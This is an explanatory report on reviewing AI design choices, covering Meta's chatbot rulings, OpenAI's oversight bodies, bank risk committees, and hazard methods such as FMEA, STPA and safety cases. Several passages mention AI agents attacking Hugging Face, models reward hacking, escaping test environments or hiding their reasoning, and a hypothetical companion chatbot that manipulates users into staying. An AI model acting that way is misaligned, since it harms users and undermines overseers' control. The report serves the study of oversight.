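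The documents are therefore better evidence that staff raised concerns than that Zuckerberg rejected all their requests. He seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis about romantic characters under 18. The allegation that he overruled staff is stronger on parental controls, but it rests on what other employees wrote about his decision, because the filing cites no messages or memos by Zuckerberg. Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions in January 2026 while it prepared a new version.

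These warnings and the approved rules point to different faults in Meta's review. If reviewers accepted the rule about children, Meta needed reviewers with a better criterion, or a shorter document that they would read properly. Better reviewers would not have helped if executives overruled people who had already recognised the danger. The sources do not show whether Sinha or Davis took part in approving the rules, so the people who would have objected may not have been among those who signed.

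Executives are sometimes right to overrule a warning. Documents from the New Mexico trial show that Meta employees estimated that Zuckerberg's 2019 decision to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default would affect the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s threat to quit New Mexico*). But encryption protects people's privacy, and the judge later declined to ban it on Facebook, partly because of its benefits. To judge such a decision, a later reviewer needs a record of what the executive knew and why they disagreed with staff.

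### What the New Mexico court decided about chatbots

In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about whether it had broken consumer protection law in what it told people, or failed to tell them, about the risks of its platforms. The PBS report *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026) gives the example of an accusation that Meta hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The verdict was not a ruling on the chatbot rules, because the state had sued in December 2023, before Meta released its AI companions.

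The penalty calculation also did not depend on who approved the chatbot rules. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

At a pretrial hearing in November 2025, Torrez won a dispute over including Meta's chatbot records, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Meta then asked the court to keep any mention of chatbots from the jury. A law professor called that request "quite aggressive" in Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026).

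In August, after a second trial, held without a jury, the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled on chatbots. The trial concerned whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. He found that people used the chatbots for sexualised conversations and that Meta should have expected this. He ordered the company to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Adults may not use them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a child. Meta must also pay $567 million towards young people's mental health, and says it will appeal (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

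Even this finding does not confirm the allegations about Zuckerberg. On the harm from chatbots, the judge cited an expert on online child exploitation who had testified about how adults and teenagers could misuse them. The judge ordered the default removed in one state but did not decide how Meta came to adopt it.

The judgment gives more detail about a different design choice, the goal of Meta's recommendation algorithms. An expert testified that developers set the goals these algorithms use to select posts and accounts, and that Meta chose engagement when it could have given more weight to safety and well-being. In an internal test in June 2019, Meta found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" (adults who befriend children in order to abuse them) were teenagers. A risk committee that saw this result would have had strong evidence that an early design choice was causing harm.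 Yet the judge found in 2026 that the algorithms still recommended children's accounts to predators if this was likely to increase engagement. Meta had detected the problem seven years earlier, so the failure came after detection.

### Overruled at Axon and OpenAI

A company can overrule outside reviewers even when they are right about a product. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside AI ethics board in 2018 and the next year followed its advice not to put facial recognition on the cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of Taser-armed drones for the police. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Within days Axon had paused the project and nine members of the board had resigned.

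The public criticism probably contributed to the pause, so the board may have had more influence by resigning than by voting. But members can resign only once, and the company then loses the people most likely to object to its next proposal. Axon's idea was also easy to recognise as dangerous. A board would find it harder to resign over a small change to a chatbot's reward signal, even if the change affected far more people.

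Employees have no vote and depend on managers to act on their reports. In a New York Times investigation from September 2026, which DT Next republished, two OpenAI employees said they had emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. They were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to messages the newspaper saw, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards.

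OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, and admitted that it needs to improve its security faster. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and its account relies on anonymous employees. If their account is accurate, the warning came early and reached people who could act on it, but the release schedule took priority. A better procedure for reporting concerns would have helped only if it had also sent the warning to someone not responsible for the schedule.

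OpenAI's leaders also overruled some employees in the Tumbler Ridge case, but that decision was about one user, while the emails were about how the company tested its newest models.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to be independent of the release schedule. It became an independent oversight committee of the board in 2024, as Peters reported for The Verge. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

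The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further commitments when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the new for-profit company. Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the company's plans, acknowledges in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the foundation can halt a model's release. According to the group's later review, which counts 20 concessions in all, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

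Delaware also requires the committee's chair and at least one other director of the foundation to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Someone on both boards would have to judge a product's safety while sharing responsibility for its commercial success.

On paper, the committee is well placed to enforce an objection, but it is less well placed to learn of a problem in the first place. Its members learn about a model from company leaders, who want to release it. Its remit in 2024 also covered "major model releases", and OpenAI might not have classed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as one.

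The membership also suits some risks better than others. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, so he is well qualified to question a reward signal. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that he worries about a catastrophic loss of control over AI and does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A committee concerned with catastrophe may spend little time on a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users.

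The record of OpenAI's committee is hard to assess. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the committee has the final say on new models, including GPT-6 Astra, but that its chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, and that its head of safety systems explained the decision. Staff objections prevailed in that case, but the committee may not have used its powers. A committee that never publicly blocks a release may be ineffective, or executives may fix problems in advance because they expect it to object. Christiano writes that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

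A directors' committee also needs staff who can investigate a model and are willing to report bad news. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, then wrote an open letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say the handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. This is one side of an employment dispute, but if it is accurate, the committee will hear about fewer problems, whatever its formal powers.

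### Evidence that review changes decisions

Almost all of the evidence on AI committees comes from cases that became public, and a committee that prevented a harm would rarely make the news. Interviews with staff give a broader picture. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Much of the interviewees' work was reactive, and often started only after bad publicity or outside pressure. A committee in such an organisation would tend to receive cases after the harm had occurred.

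In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that ethics staff at technology companies struggled to get attention from teams preparing to launch products. The companies rewarded measurable results, and ethical harm often cannot be measured. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff needed. Those who raised a problem took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

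Both studies apply directly to AI committees, because they describe the same kind of company and often the same jobs. They explain why a committee might never receive a referral, or why an objection might fail. They cannot show how often this happens, because the interviewees described their own experience and nobody checked how many harmful products their companies had released.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place much earlier. Researchers seeking money from participating grant programmes write a statement on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it, then revise it with a panel of academics from several fields. They cannot receive the grant until they complete this process. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the review's first year, with an AI grant programme, in *Ethics and society review*. Of the researchers surveyed, 58%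 felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

This is encouraging because a panel that changes a project's design can prevent a harmful default from being built. But the survey was small, with a margin of error from 40% to 77%, and researchers may have overstated the influence of a panel whose approval they would need again. The evaluation did not measure whether the finished projects caused less harm. A company would also find the arrangement harder to copy, because Stanford's panel acts before researchers receive any funding, while a company's committee may have to stop a product on which the company has already spent a great deal.

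### Lessons from banks

Banks have had risk committees for longer, and economists can compare their results. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, and had pay closer to the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

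Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2009 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst trading days of the year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

The study supports the idea that a risk function needs status as well as expertise. It does not prove that a stronger risk function caused the better results, because cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and make safer loans. The economists used statistical methods to reduce this problem but could not assign risk officers to banks at random.

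The banking study applies only partly to AI. A bad loan eventually costs the bank money, so its shareholders have a reason to want a strong risk officer, whereas an AI company can profit from a model that flatters its users. Banks also have an agreed way to count bad loans, while AI companies still disagree about how to measure flattery. The study is therefore most relevant to AI failures that would hurt the company, such as an agent breaking into a customer's systems.

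The Wells Fargo scandal is a closer parallel to harm caused by a default. The American bank set its branch staff demanding targets for selling accounts and cards, and many staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with the authorities. Its independent directors investigated and published their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in 2017.

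Wells Fargo's independent directors concluded that the root cause was the bank's sales culture and performance management system, which put staff under pressure to sell products that people did not want or need. For years, however, managers had treated the unauthorised accounts as misconduct by individuals. They investigated each case, dismissed the employee and kept the sales targets. The chief executive, John Stumpf, was reassured that only about 1% of staff lost their jobs over this in a year, but that figure covered only the people the bank had caught and did not explain why they had done it.

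The directors criticised the bank's lawyers, personnel managers and risk staff for also dealing with cases one at a time, which hid the pattern, and for deferring too much to the managers who ran the branches. In 2015 managers told the board's risk committee of 230 dismissals, and the directors learned only from the 2016 settlements that the total was about 5,300.

Companies that triage AI conversations can miss a cause shared by many cases if they only ban individual users. A committee could guard against this by asking how many similar cases there are in total and which targets or rewards might connect them.

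The comparison with Wells Fargo has limits. Employees broke the bank's rules to meet its targets and had reason to hide it, whereas a model may behave badly while following every rule. An AI company also has records of every conversation, so it would find it easier to count how often a pattern occurs. Directors of the bank wrote the report, and they had an interest in blaming managers for what the board had not known.

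In 2004, Wells Fargo's internal investigators reported that cases of staff cheating to meet sales targets had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or removing the targets. The bank did not abolish them for branch staff until October 2016.

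## Reviewing design choices when they are made

Wells Fargo kept its sales targets for twelve years after its own investigators had questioned them. A company can change a target more easily before it has built products and budgets around it. To review its defaults at that stage, and to reconsider them later, a company needs:

- a register of consequential defaults, with an owner and a reason for each
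- change control over rewards, behaviour specifications and system prompts
- a hazard analysis before training, which asks how each default could cause harm
- a prediction of how each hazard would show in the system's outputs
- somebody with the authority to block a default
- a rule that repeated complaints or flags reopen the original decision

Engineers in other industries already use similar methods, and AI researchers have begun to adapt them.

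Suppose a company charges adults a monthly fee for friendly conversation with a companion chatbot, and it wants more users to return within seven days. Its training team plans to build a reward model that predicts from a conversation whether the user will return, then train the chatbot to raise that prediction. People tend to return to a product they like, which makes the plan sound reasonable, but they may also return because they are lonely and the chatbot has talked them out of seeing their friends.

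### An audit during development

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit that takes place while a team is still building a product. A separate group of employees carries it out in five stages:

1. *Scoping.* The auditors ask what the product is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's stated principles apply.
2. *Mapping.* They find out who makes which decisions, interview those people and start a list of possible failures.
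3. *Artifact collection.* They gather documents about the data, the model and the design, and can make the team write any that are missing.
4. *Testing.* They test the product for the failures they consider most important.
5. *Reflection.* They compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan with the engineers, which may mean changing or abandoning the product.

With the companion chatbot, the auditors would find the target for return visits during scoping, when changing it would take very little work. Raji and colleagues also tell auditors to look for what a team's metrics leave out, and in this case a count of return visits leaves out why people came back.

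The audit's records go into a *design history file*, an idea from the medical device industry. American law requires device makers to document each stage of the design, including changes, so that an inspector can check how the product reached its final form. Raji and colleagues want a similar file for algorithms, so that a later reviewer can reconstruct the main decisions.

Raji and colleagues illustrated their audit method with a fictional consultancy and two invented projects, a photo booth triggered by smiles and a tool for detecting child abuse. These examples show which documents an audit would produce, but not whether it would prevent harm. They also point to industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, where internal audits have helped to control risk. But those industries have other compulsory checks, so an AI company that copied only the internal audit might not do as well.

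Raji and colleagues call their own process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and critics could reasonably call it paperwork. A team with a deadline can fill in forms without thinking, so they advise against yes/no questions. A team can answer "Have you considered lonely users?" by ticking a box. Asking "How did you assess the effect on lonely users, and what did you find?" instead requires an answer that somebody can check. This helps only if the auditors read the answers, because a team can still write a paragraph that means nothing.

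### The register of defaults

Raji and colleagues leave open how a company should decide what deserves a full audit. A company that leaves the decision to each team will miss defaults the team considers ordinary, such as rewarding return visits. It is safer to require an entry for certain types of choice, whether or not anyone is worried about them. These could include every reward signal, and any setting that affects most users and that they cannot see or switch off.

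The first version of the chatbot's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Default | Training rewards replies that raise the predicted chance of a return visit within seven days |
| Where it is set | Reward configuration, at 30% of the total score |
| Owner | The head of training, by name |
| Reason | Return visits are easy to measure, and the team believes they show that people enjoy the chatbot |
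| Rejected alternatives | Asking users a month later whether the chatbot had helped them (slow, and few would reply); thumbs-up ratings (likely to reward flattery) |
| Who it affects | All users, none of whom can switch it off |
| Main hazard | The chatbot discourages people from leaving the conversation or seeing friends |

The row on rejected alternatives is the hardest to fill in later. Wu argues that auditors who arrive after development often cannot find out which options a team considered or why it chose one, because official documents tend to give a tidied account of the result. She proposes that an observer record developers' work as it happens. An observer would capture more than a register does, including assumptions nobody thought to write down, but few companies would let one follow every team. Completing the entry before training starts is a less demanding compromise.

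According to the entry, the team rejected thumbs-up ratings because people might use them to reward the wrong thing. A reviewer could ask why the same objection doesn't apply to return visits.

### Keeping the register accurate

A register becomes misleading as soon as somebody changes a setting without recording the change. Under change control, the training software could block any run whose reward configuration did not match the approved entry. A similar check on system prompts would have stopped the unauthorised change to Grok. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised stricter tests before launch. Change control would apply earlier, when somebody proposed adding users' ratings to the reward.

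The rule has to cover weights as well as signals. If the company approves the return reward at 5% of the score and an engineer later raises it to 30%, the signal is the same but the chatbot may behave very differently. Because changes can interact, the company also needs to approve the release that combines them.

Delay is a serious objection if every small edit needs a meeting. Suppose a company makes 200 changes a month to its prompts, rewards and rules. Reviewing each one for two hours would take 400 hours a month, or two to three full-time reviewers. If only 20 of the changes affect an entry in the register and get the two-hour review, and the other 180 get a five-minute check, the total falls to 55 hours. The five-minute check then has to catch any consequential change that somebody has labelled as minor.

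After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened security in its research systems, and the new measures caused significant costs and delays to its most advanced research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. Those measures involved rebuilding infrastructure, so a register would probably need far fewer resources. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) notes that teams often detect ethical defects during testing late in development, which can also cause long delays. None of this evidence measures whether early review saves more time than it takes.

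### Scoring each possible failure

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a method for deciding which hazards to deal with first. The American military introduced it in the 1940s, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. For each component of a product, analysts write down how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*. *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022) explains that a higher number means a greater risk.

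For the companion chatbot, the analysts might compare the return reward with a rare, obvious error:

| Hazard | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot discourages users from leaving or seeing friends | 8 | 9 | 9 | 648 |
| The chatbot gives a crisis hotline number with a wrong digit | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |

Both could do serious harm. The wrong phone number is rare, and anyone who dials it will notice. The reward affects every conversation, and its effect is hard to detect because the replies sound affectionate and users keep coming back. The reward scores far higher, although most review teams would probably fix the phone number first because it is clearly a mistake.

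Statisticians object that multiplying these scores is unsound because the scores are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The ranking of hazards can therefore depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one hazard scores 4 × 9 × 9 = 324 and another scores 8 × 4 × 9 = 288. If the company renumbered severity level 8 as 10, and raised the levels above it to keep the order, the second hazard would score 360 and overtake the first, although neither hazard had changed.

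Very different hazards can also get the same overall score. A minor annoyance scored 2 × 6 × 4 gets 48, the same as the wrong hotline number. The individual scores are often guesses, and *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) concludes that their product is "a rather uncertain figure of merit". Companies also use different scales, as *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) points out, so a score of 648 at one may not mean the same at another.

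Users of the method usually reply that the number is only for deciding what to look at first. They can check whether a ranking depends on small differences of opinion. If the analysts lower all three scores for the return reward by one point, it still gets 7 × 8 × 8 = 448, while raising all three scores for the hotline error by one point gives only 9 × 3 × 4 = 108. The reward still ranks first, although two hazards with scores of 300 and 320 might well swap places.

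Another reply is to add a rule that applies however low the other scores are, such as reviewing every hazard with a severity of 8 or more. Both hazards in the table would then get attention. Some companies could avoid multiplication by using a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment using Fuzzy Theory* (2020) describes using fuzzy logic, a mathematical treatment of vague categories, to combine judgements that experts give in words. This handles vagueness better, but the result still depends on the quality of the experts' judgement. AI companies have an advantage because, after launch, they can replace the guess about occurrence with a rate measured from conversation logs.

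FMEA has a more basic problem with harm caused by defaults. Analysts look for components that fail, but the return reward would be working as the team intended. They can still include it by counting "works as intended but harms the user" as a failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a similar example, in which training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers and the resulting model deceives people in pursuit of its goals. But analysts have to think of the entry first, and *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that FMEA cannot detect complex ethical failures that arise from the whole system.

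In 2020 Raji and colleagues knew of no case of anyone using FMEA to examine ethical risks in a large-scale AI product. Language models have since made it easier to try. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that the models speed up drafting and suggest new possible failures, but score those failures inconsistently, so people have to check the results. Faster drafting could make the paperwork problem worse if it produces long forms that nobody reads.

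### Finding hazards when nothing has failed

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is better suited to harm caused by defaults, because it doesn't require any component to fail. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems in which parts that each work correctly can together cause an accident. Engineers use it in industries such as aviation, rail and defence. Each of its four steps can be applied to the companion chatbot.

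The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. A loss is anything that the people affected find unacceptable, and according to *E-LENS* (2025) it can include a loss of fairness or reputation. For the chatbot, one loss is that users drift away from their friends. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as the chatbot discouraging users from seeing other people. The analysts then restate the hazard as the constraint that the chatbot must not discourage users from seeing other people. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same method to more dangerous systems and derives the constraint that safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities.

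The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. At the chatbot company, product managers set the target, the training team sets the reward, training changes the model, and the model talks to users. The only information the product managers get back is the share of users who returned within seven days.

The analysts then take each decision in the diagram and consider four ways it could become unsafe:

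| How a decision can become unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody makes it | The product managers don't ask for a lower weight when complaints increase |
| Somebody makes it, and it causes harm | The training team applies the reward to conversations with isolated users |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The training team removes the reward after the next model has already learned from the old model's replies |
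| It lasts too long or not long enough | The company keeps a reward that it introduced for a three-month trial |

OpenAI's goblins are a real example of bad timing, since the company removed the cause after it had started training the next model.

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe decision might happen. At the chatbot company, the managers believe people who return are satisfied, and none of the information they receive could correct this belief. The remedy is to give them better information, for example by asking a random sample of users each month whether they see their friends more or less than before. An FMEA of the reward alone could easily have missed this problem, because the fault is in what the managers know.

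*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a Dutch tool that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The main steps worked for all three, but the researchers had to adapt them for models that are hard to interpret or that act with little human supervision. They found that the analysis could reveal hazards that build up from several small problems, and could connect a harm to the people able to reduce it. Investigators need this information to trace a pattern of harmful behaviour back to a design decision.

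*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the leading AI companies mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts in their safety frameworks but do not describe any systematic way of finding hazards. It concludes that STPA can identify causes of hazards that less structured methods may miss. It also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, analysed the reliability of a service and found defects. According to Google, doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

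The Google result is promising, but it is an estimate made with hindsight and concerns services breaking down, not products that work but harm their users. Rismani and colleagues selected projects whose teams would give them close access, and they did not compare their findings with those of another method. Neither study measured whether harm to users fell. If one analysis takes two people five months, a company with dozens of entries in its register has time for a full STPA of only the most worrying ones.

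### A test that could prove the team wrong

The hazard analysis is more useful if the team has to predict what the harm would look like in the chatbot's replies. Without a prediction, the team can reinterpret almost any result after launch as a sign that people enjoy the product. For the return reward, the team might predict that when users say they have to leave or have plans with friends, the chatbot will try to change their minds more often than a person would.

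The company has no replies to test before training, so it first approves only a small trial run. It writes 500 messages in which a user says goodbye or mentions plans, and collects the trial model's answers. As an external baseline, experienced volunteers from a befriending charity, which provides company for lonely people, answer the same messages. Graders who don't know where each answer came from count how many answers discourage the user from going.

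The company sets the pass mark in advance. The chatbot passes only if the team shows, with 95% confidence, that it discourages users at most 3 percentage points more often than the volunteers do. An inconclusive result therefore counts as a fail.

Suppose the volunteers discourage the user in 20 answers (4%) and the chatbot does so in 60 (12%). The gap is 8 points, and the true gap is probably between 5 and 11, so the chatbot fails. The team also tests a version trained without the return reward, and it discourages the user about as often as the volunteers do. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem.

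The team then trains another version, cutting the reward's weight from 30% to 5%. This version discourages the user in 22 answers, or 4.4%. The gap is now 0.4 percentage points and, allowing for chance, is unlikely to exceed about 2.5, so the version passes.

A pass on this test doesn't prove that the reward is safe. The trial model may behave differently from the full one, so the company has to repeat the test before launch. The test messages also cover only the behaviour the team predicted.

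### Who can refuse approval

Nobody whose bonus depends on return visits should approve the return reward. At the chatbot company, the head of safety makes the decision and can block the training run. The chief executive can overrule that decision, but only by entering a name and a reason in the register.

Companies can keep reviewers in a separate department or place them in product teams. A reviewer inside the team hears about a new reward as soon as someone suggests it and understands how it works. But after a year of working to the team's deadlines and making friends there, the reviewer may adopt the team's view of what counts as a problem. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that even a separate internal auditor has an interest in the company's success.

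In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams now shared the company's work on catastrophic risks, while a single internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, handled governance (Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The committee's leaders serve one-year terms, which could help keep them from growing too close to any one team but also gives them less time to learn the job. There is no good evidence on whether this arrangement made reviewers more or less likely to object.

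Another compromise is to let a reviewer work with the product team but have someone outside the team decide their pay and promotion. That protects the reviewer from the team's manager, but not from the company's leaders. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president made many of its day-to-day security decisions together with its chief information security officer. A reviewer's objection is unlikely to succeed if the executive who makes the final decision also wants the release to go ahead.

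### Complaints that reopen the decision

The head of safety at the chatbot company approves the return reward at 5% for six months. Under the approval, the company must reopen the decision if there are 25 complaints or flags about the same behaviour within 30 days, or if the chatbot fails a monthly repeat of the goodbye test.

Six weeks after launch, 31 users have complained that the chatbot keeps promising to tell them something important tomorrow. Nobody had predicted this. The chatbot has learned to leave people with a cliffhanger, but it still passes the test because it now says goodbye warmly. Each reply looks harmless on its own, so a support worker might apologise to the user and close the case. An engineer might add "do not tease the user" to the system prompt, but the chatbot might then bring people back in another way.

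Under the reopening rule, the head of safety receives the complaints with the original register entry and has 14 days to decide whether the company should reward return visits at all. If nobody decides in that time, the company switches users to the version trained without the reward. Without the deadline, a busy company could keep a harmful default by postponing the decision.

The completed part of the entry would read:

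| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk priority number | 648 at a weight of 30% |
| Predicted sign of harm | The chatbot discourages users from leaving or seeing friends |
| Test and baseline | 500 messages, compared with answers from befriending volunteers |
| Result | Failed at 30% (12% against 4%); passed at 5% (4.4% against 4%) |
| Approval | Head of safety, for six months, at no more than 5% |
| Reopening trigger | 25 similar complaints or flags in 30 days, or a failed monthly test |
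| Status | Reopened after 31 complaints about cliffhangers |

For a product with a million users, a threshold of 25 complaints would mean 25,000 people are affected before the company reopens a decision, if only one affected user in 1,000 complains. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner, but coincidences or organised campaigns would reopen more decisions. People who enjoy AI behaviour that harms them will not complain, so the company should still read a random sample of conversations.

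Nobody can foresee every harm, as the cliffhangers show, and this is the most common objection to early review. The register still helped because it told the company which reward was likely to be responsible, who owned it and which version to go back to. Without those records, the company would have had to trace the behaviour through every part of the product.

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a version of early review for its most advanced models. It relies on *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a model, including its design and training.

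OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge as models become more capable.

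华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese account of the guidelines, describes how the review would work. The training team writes the safety case. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report that includes an independent view of the risk, and the team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case in their performance review. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

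These guidelines include most of what the companion chatbot's review needed: a named owner, an argument written in advance, authority to block and a way to reopen the decision. The dissent report is a useful addition because it makes disagreement part of someone's job. The chatbot company could have asked a dissenter to find ways to raise return visits without discouraging goodbyes, and the dissenter might have thought of the cliffhanger.

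However, OpenAI designed the guidelines mainly for models that cheat in training, break out of their test environment or hide what they are doing. One aim is to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The companion chatbot would be doing what its developers intended, since its users really would return. A safety case could show that the model was secure, closely monitored and honest about its reasoning, and reviewers could still approve the reward for return visits.

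The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company uses or releases the finished model, so they would not apply to a new system prompt or memory feature. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later proposed making developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability, but leaves open how anyone would enforce this. This proposal is also limited in scope, because a companion chatbot could harm its users without being capable enough to reach the first threshold.

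The blogger thezvi supports the guidelines but has two reservations that apply to early review in general. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he worries about relying on a list of risks, since a company can deal with every item and still miss the risk that matters. He would also give vetoes to more people, including the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold that power alone.

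Giving more reviewers a veto would make it harder to push a dangerous run through, but it would also stop more safe ones. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently block 10% of safe runs, the company will lose 27% of its safe runs. With six reviewers, it will lose 47%. OpenAI could reduce this loss by requiring a reviewer who blocks a run to say what evidence would change their mind.

The dissent report also depends on employees feeling safe to disagree. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues describe the freedom to raise concerns without fear as a safety mechanism. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety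 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but whoever writes the next dissent report may be more cautious if their colleagues believe the letter.

By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Slower releases are not evidence that the process prevents harm. The process was only weeks old, and OpenAI had changed its security, monitoring and training at the same time, so even a sharp fall in incidents would not show which change was responsible.

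### Early review and learning from deployment

AI companies have often preferred to release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it, an approach that OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left the company in October 2026 and criticised this approach in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that a company that fixes problems only as they emerge is bound to have failures. He wants AI developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which use several layers of protection so that one mistake does not cause a disaster.

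His comparison also partly supports the other side. Aviation and nuclear engineers learned many of their rules from accidents, some of which killed many people. Their early reviews work well partly because they know what has gone wrong before. Developers of companion chatbots have far less experience to draw on, and they can learn some of what they need only from real users.

Deployment is a good way to learn about harm that people notice quickly and the company can reverse, such as GPT-4o's flattery. It works badly when the harm builds up slowly or users like the behaviour that causes it. A company that launched the companion chatbot without a review would see return visits rise and might conclude that the reward was a success. To recognise a failure, it would have to decide before launch which results would count as one, which is a form of early review.

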